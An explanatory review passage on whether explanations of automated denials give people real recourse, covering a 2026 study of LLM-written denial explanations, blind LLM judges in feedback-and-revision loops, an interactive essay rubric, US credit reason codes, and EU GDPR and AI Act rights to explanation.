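The problem is sharper when a decision is simply yes or no. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in, and federal rules bar it for either reason alone. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application. It correctly explained that the assets exceed the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will turn it down again because of the home.

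The explanation lacks what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites, other than a change to the request itself, would reverse the decision. For example, a student who is refused one kind of grant does not get recourse by applying for another kind.

In symbols, x is the application and D(x) is the decision. C is the set of features that the explanation cites, G is the set of features that define the request, and Δ is everything in C that is not in G. Then

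RV = 1 if D(y) = allow for some y that matches x on every feature outside Δ, and RV = 0 otherwise

In the housing case, Δ contains only the family's assets. Any application y that differs from x only in its assets still includes the home, so D(y) = deny and RV = 0. If the explanation had cited both facts, RV would be 1.

A "reason" here is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a denial. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it misses a reason, all the facts in that reason stay in place and still force a denial. Otherwise, the facts left in place are not enough to force a denial, so some change to the cited facts must reverse the decision.

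Whether one true reason is enough therefore depends on whether the reasons overlap. Suppose a program stops someone from editing a file for two reasons. The first is that the person is not on the team and the file is private. The second is that the person is not on the team and the project is archived. Joining the team removes both reasons, so an explanation that gives either one in full is recourse-valid. The family's assets and its home do not overlap, so citing only one of them cannot be enough.

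The rules determine whether addressing one reason for a denial would reverse it, so anyone can work this out before a model writes an explanation. Arunkumar V translated seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to documents, code and computing resources, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by addressing only one of them. These percentages give every possible combination of facts equal weight, so they do not measure how often real applicants face the problem.

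### 141,750 explanations of denials

Arunkumar V then had 20 language models explain denials from these systems, and scored 141,750 explanations. The default prompt gave a model the request, the rules and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. When a person extracted the facts from 200 explanations instead, the result was the same for 95% of them.

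The table gives the share of explanations that were recourse-valid, for denials that had several reasons.

| Models | Recourse-valid |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 5 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |

Four open models scored between 40% and 77% with little or no reasoning, and between 89% and 99% with reasoning. But performance fell as the number of separate reasons grew. With four or more reasons, six of the nine commercial or reasoning models dropped below 80%.

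Checking whether an explanation cited a true reason was almost no help in identifying the explanations that would fail. The check scored 0.49 at separating valid explanations from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller open models, it scored 0.93 when a denial had only one reason. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason completely, 37% would have left the person with another denial.

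LLM judges also missed this problem when they were asked whether an explanation was correct. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, but these ratings predicted recourse only slightly better than guessing (0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67, so the better question also requires a capable judge.

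The wording of the original prompt also mattered. Telling three small models to say exactly what would need to change had little effect, but telling models to name every rule that caused the denial raised the scores of all 14 open models that had been below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made the explanations longer, and they cited more irrelevant facts.

Recourse validity is a generous standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would alter the outcome, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar V therefore also tested the advice of three small models exactly as written. Between 25% and 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time.

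Sometimes no advice would help, because the denial rests on a fact the applicant cannot change, such as citizenship. In the three benefit systems, this was true of 45% to 86% of the possible denials with several reasons. An honest explanation would in those cases include advice not to reapply, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations included it.

All of this concerns exact rules, such as those a program can apply to determine whether a family qualifies for housing. No program can determine in the same way whether an essay has improved. Essay scores also tend to change gradually, so correcting one real fault often helps a little, even if not enough to pass. Measuring recourse validity also means accepting the rules as given. A family that learns about both rules that disqualify it knows what it would have to change, but not why owning a home should count against it.

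### A judge that has not seen the assignment

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested whether acting on a judge's criticism improves the work. A language model wrote answers, a judge reported faults in them, and the model revised them in response. The judge did not score the revisions. On the main test, IFEval, each instruction includes requirements such as a length limit or a required keyword, and a program checks whether the answer meets them.

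The researchers compared two judges, one that received the relevant material and an uninformed one that did not. On IFEval and the arithmetic problems, the uninformed judge received only the answer. On the factual questions, it also received the question but not the source text.

| Feedback | IFEval requirements met | Factual questions right | Arithmetic problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
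| Report from the uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfectly accurate report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model did worse when it revised with the uninformed judge's reports than when it revised without a report. With the reports, it fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that its answers had already met. With only an instruction to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as unmet, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a smaller experiment with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

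Because a judge that has not seen the instruction at all is an extreme case, the researchers also tried showing it the user's request without the specific requirements, as might happen if a developer keeps them in a separate file. Acting on its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, while an instruction to revise raised it by about 6. A teacher could run into the same problem by giving an LLM judge the uniforms essay without the assignment. If the assignment set a 600-word limit, a sensible-looking suggestion to add two examples could take the essay over it.

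On that smaller set of IFEval answers, the informed judge's written reports produced a gain of 5.9 points, the same as a bare instruction to revise. A score from 1 to 5 without any explanation produced a slightly smaller gain of 3.6 points. The model could still read the original instruction, so it could find many of its mistakes without help. It had no such guide for arithmetic, where an instruction to revise led it to abandon correct solutions.

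The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5. Uninformed reports again lowered results on all three tasks, but informed ones raised them by 6 to 16 points. The harm from missing material is therefore better established than any fixed benefit from supplying it, because the benefit depends on how accurate the judge is.

### Students revising with iRULER

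In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) had 48 university students revise short argumentative essays with one of three kinds of feedback from GPT-4.1. One group got an overall score and a general comment. Another got a rubric with a score for each criterion. The third used iRULER, an interactive rubric that explains why the essay got its level and why it did not get a higher one, and suggests edits that would reach the higher level. The other two groups could ask for suggestions in a chat.

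Each student also revised two essays without help, one before using the feedback and one afterwards. The last column shows how much more the student improved the second essay than the first.

| Feedback | Gain while using it, out of 100 | Extra gain afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Score and general comment | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Rubric with scores | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| iRULER | 30.8 | 9.7 |

While students were using the feedback, iRULER's lead over the ordinary rubric was not statistically significant by this measure, but it was when a second LLM judge scored the essays without the rubric (26.7 points against 19.2).

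An LLM judge measured these gains using the same rubric as the feedback, so students could have learned to raise the judge's scores without writing better essays. To check this, Bai and colleagues had two experienced tutors score 96 of the essays. The judge's total scores agreed closely with the tutors' (weighted kappa of 0.88), so the gains are unlikely to be only an artefact of the judge's scoring. Agreement was weakest on content (0.53), the criterion most relevant to a fault like thin evidence.

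The gain while using iRULER comes partly from edits that the model wrote and the student only accepted. The unaided result is better evidence that students learned something, but the whole session lasted an hour, so it cannot show whether they would remember it.

Some students noticed that an essay's score did not always match its quality. Two in the general-comment group complained that their scores hardly changed after they revised, and one said this made them want to give up. A student using iRULER worried that it would produce "longer and longer texts, but there's no content that's being added".

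### How lenders turn points into reasons

Lenders have had to explain scores for much longer than developers of LLM judges have. A credit scoring system gives an applicant points for each factor, such as payment history, and compares the total with a pass mark. A lender that refuses someone credit in the United States usually has to name the factors that mattered most, often using short standard phrases called reason codes.

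The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes two acceptable ways to choose them in its official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Or it can compare the applicant with the average of everyone who applied. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant gets 170:

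| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Points below | Average of all applicants | Points below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Share of credit limit used | 35 | 55 | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 45 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 30 | −5 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 32 | 240 | 70 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who just passed gives "share of credit limit used" and "length of credit history". Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives "payment history" first, then "share of credit limit used". Both lists accurately describe the same score, as the two ways of calculating a contribution from evidence phrases did for the uniforms essay.

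Neither list shows the applicant what would be enough to pass. If the applicant pays off debt until the share of the credit limit in use earns 55 points, the total rises to 190, and the lender will still refuse. To pass by changing that factor alone, the applicant would need 65 points for it, which the system may not offer. A longer credit history would help too, but the applicant can only wait for that. A more useful notice would also include the 30-point shortfall and a combination of changes that would close it.

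### What US lenders have to disclose

Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending, requires the stated reasons to be specific. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

The CFPB's commentary in effect requires explanations to be faithful, since the reasons a lender gives must be the ones it used in its decision. If the lender used a scoring system, it can cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

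They require little beyond that. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the connection with repaying a loan is unclear, but it does not have to explain the connection. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Arunkumar V points out that a notice could follow this advice and still give no recourse, if more than four facts were each enough for a refusal.

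### The EU ruling on a €10 phone contract

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because her credit was rated inadequate in an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

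The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand them. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable result it had disclosed, which she could not work out from knowing that the weights were equal.

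The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles testing whether acting on an explanation changes the outcome, but the person may not be able to make the change described. A customer might learn that she would have passed if she were ten years older. She can't act on this information, but it could help her challenge the decision as unfair.

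The ruling treats the right to an explanation mainly as a way to contest a decision. It requires companies that claim a trade secret to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company cannot always avoid it by leaving the final decision to someone else. Under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

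### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that evaluate school exams or assess loan applications, as Euronews reported in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Under Article 86, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

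Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover an exam in which a teacher reads an LLM judge's mark and confirms it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a case like the phone contract would probably remain under the GDPR.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, its original start date. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But those rules are in a different chapter of the Act, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that provisions the amendment did not postpone took effect on the original date. However, Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those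 postponed, so people will probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

### Method, decisive factors or justification

The three sets of rules ask for different things:

| Legal rule | Method | Decisive factors | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Not required | The principal reasons for refusal | Not required |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language | Which personal data counted; how different data would have changed the result may be enough | Not required |
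| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the decision | The "main elements" of the decision | Not expressly required |

None of them expressly requires an organisation to defend the norm behind its decision, which makes some challenges easier than others. For example, the customer in Austria could show that the company had used the wrong address without knowing why addresses should affect credit. To argue that addresses shouldn't count at all, she would need to know what the company thought an address showed about her.

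Article 86 is vaguely worded, so courts could interpret it as requiring more. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisations' association, argues that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, an exam board that named "use of evidence" as the main element in a failing mark might also have to tell the student what standard of evidence it applied.
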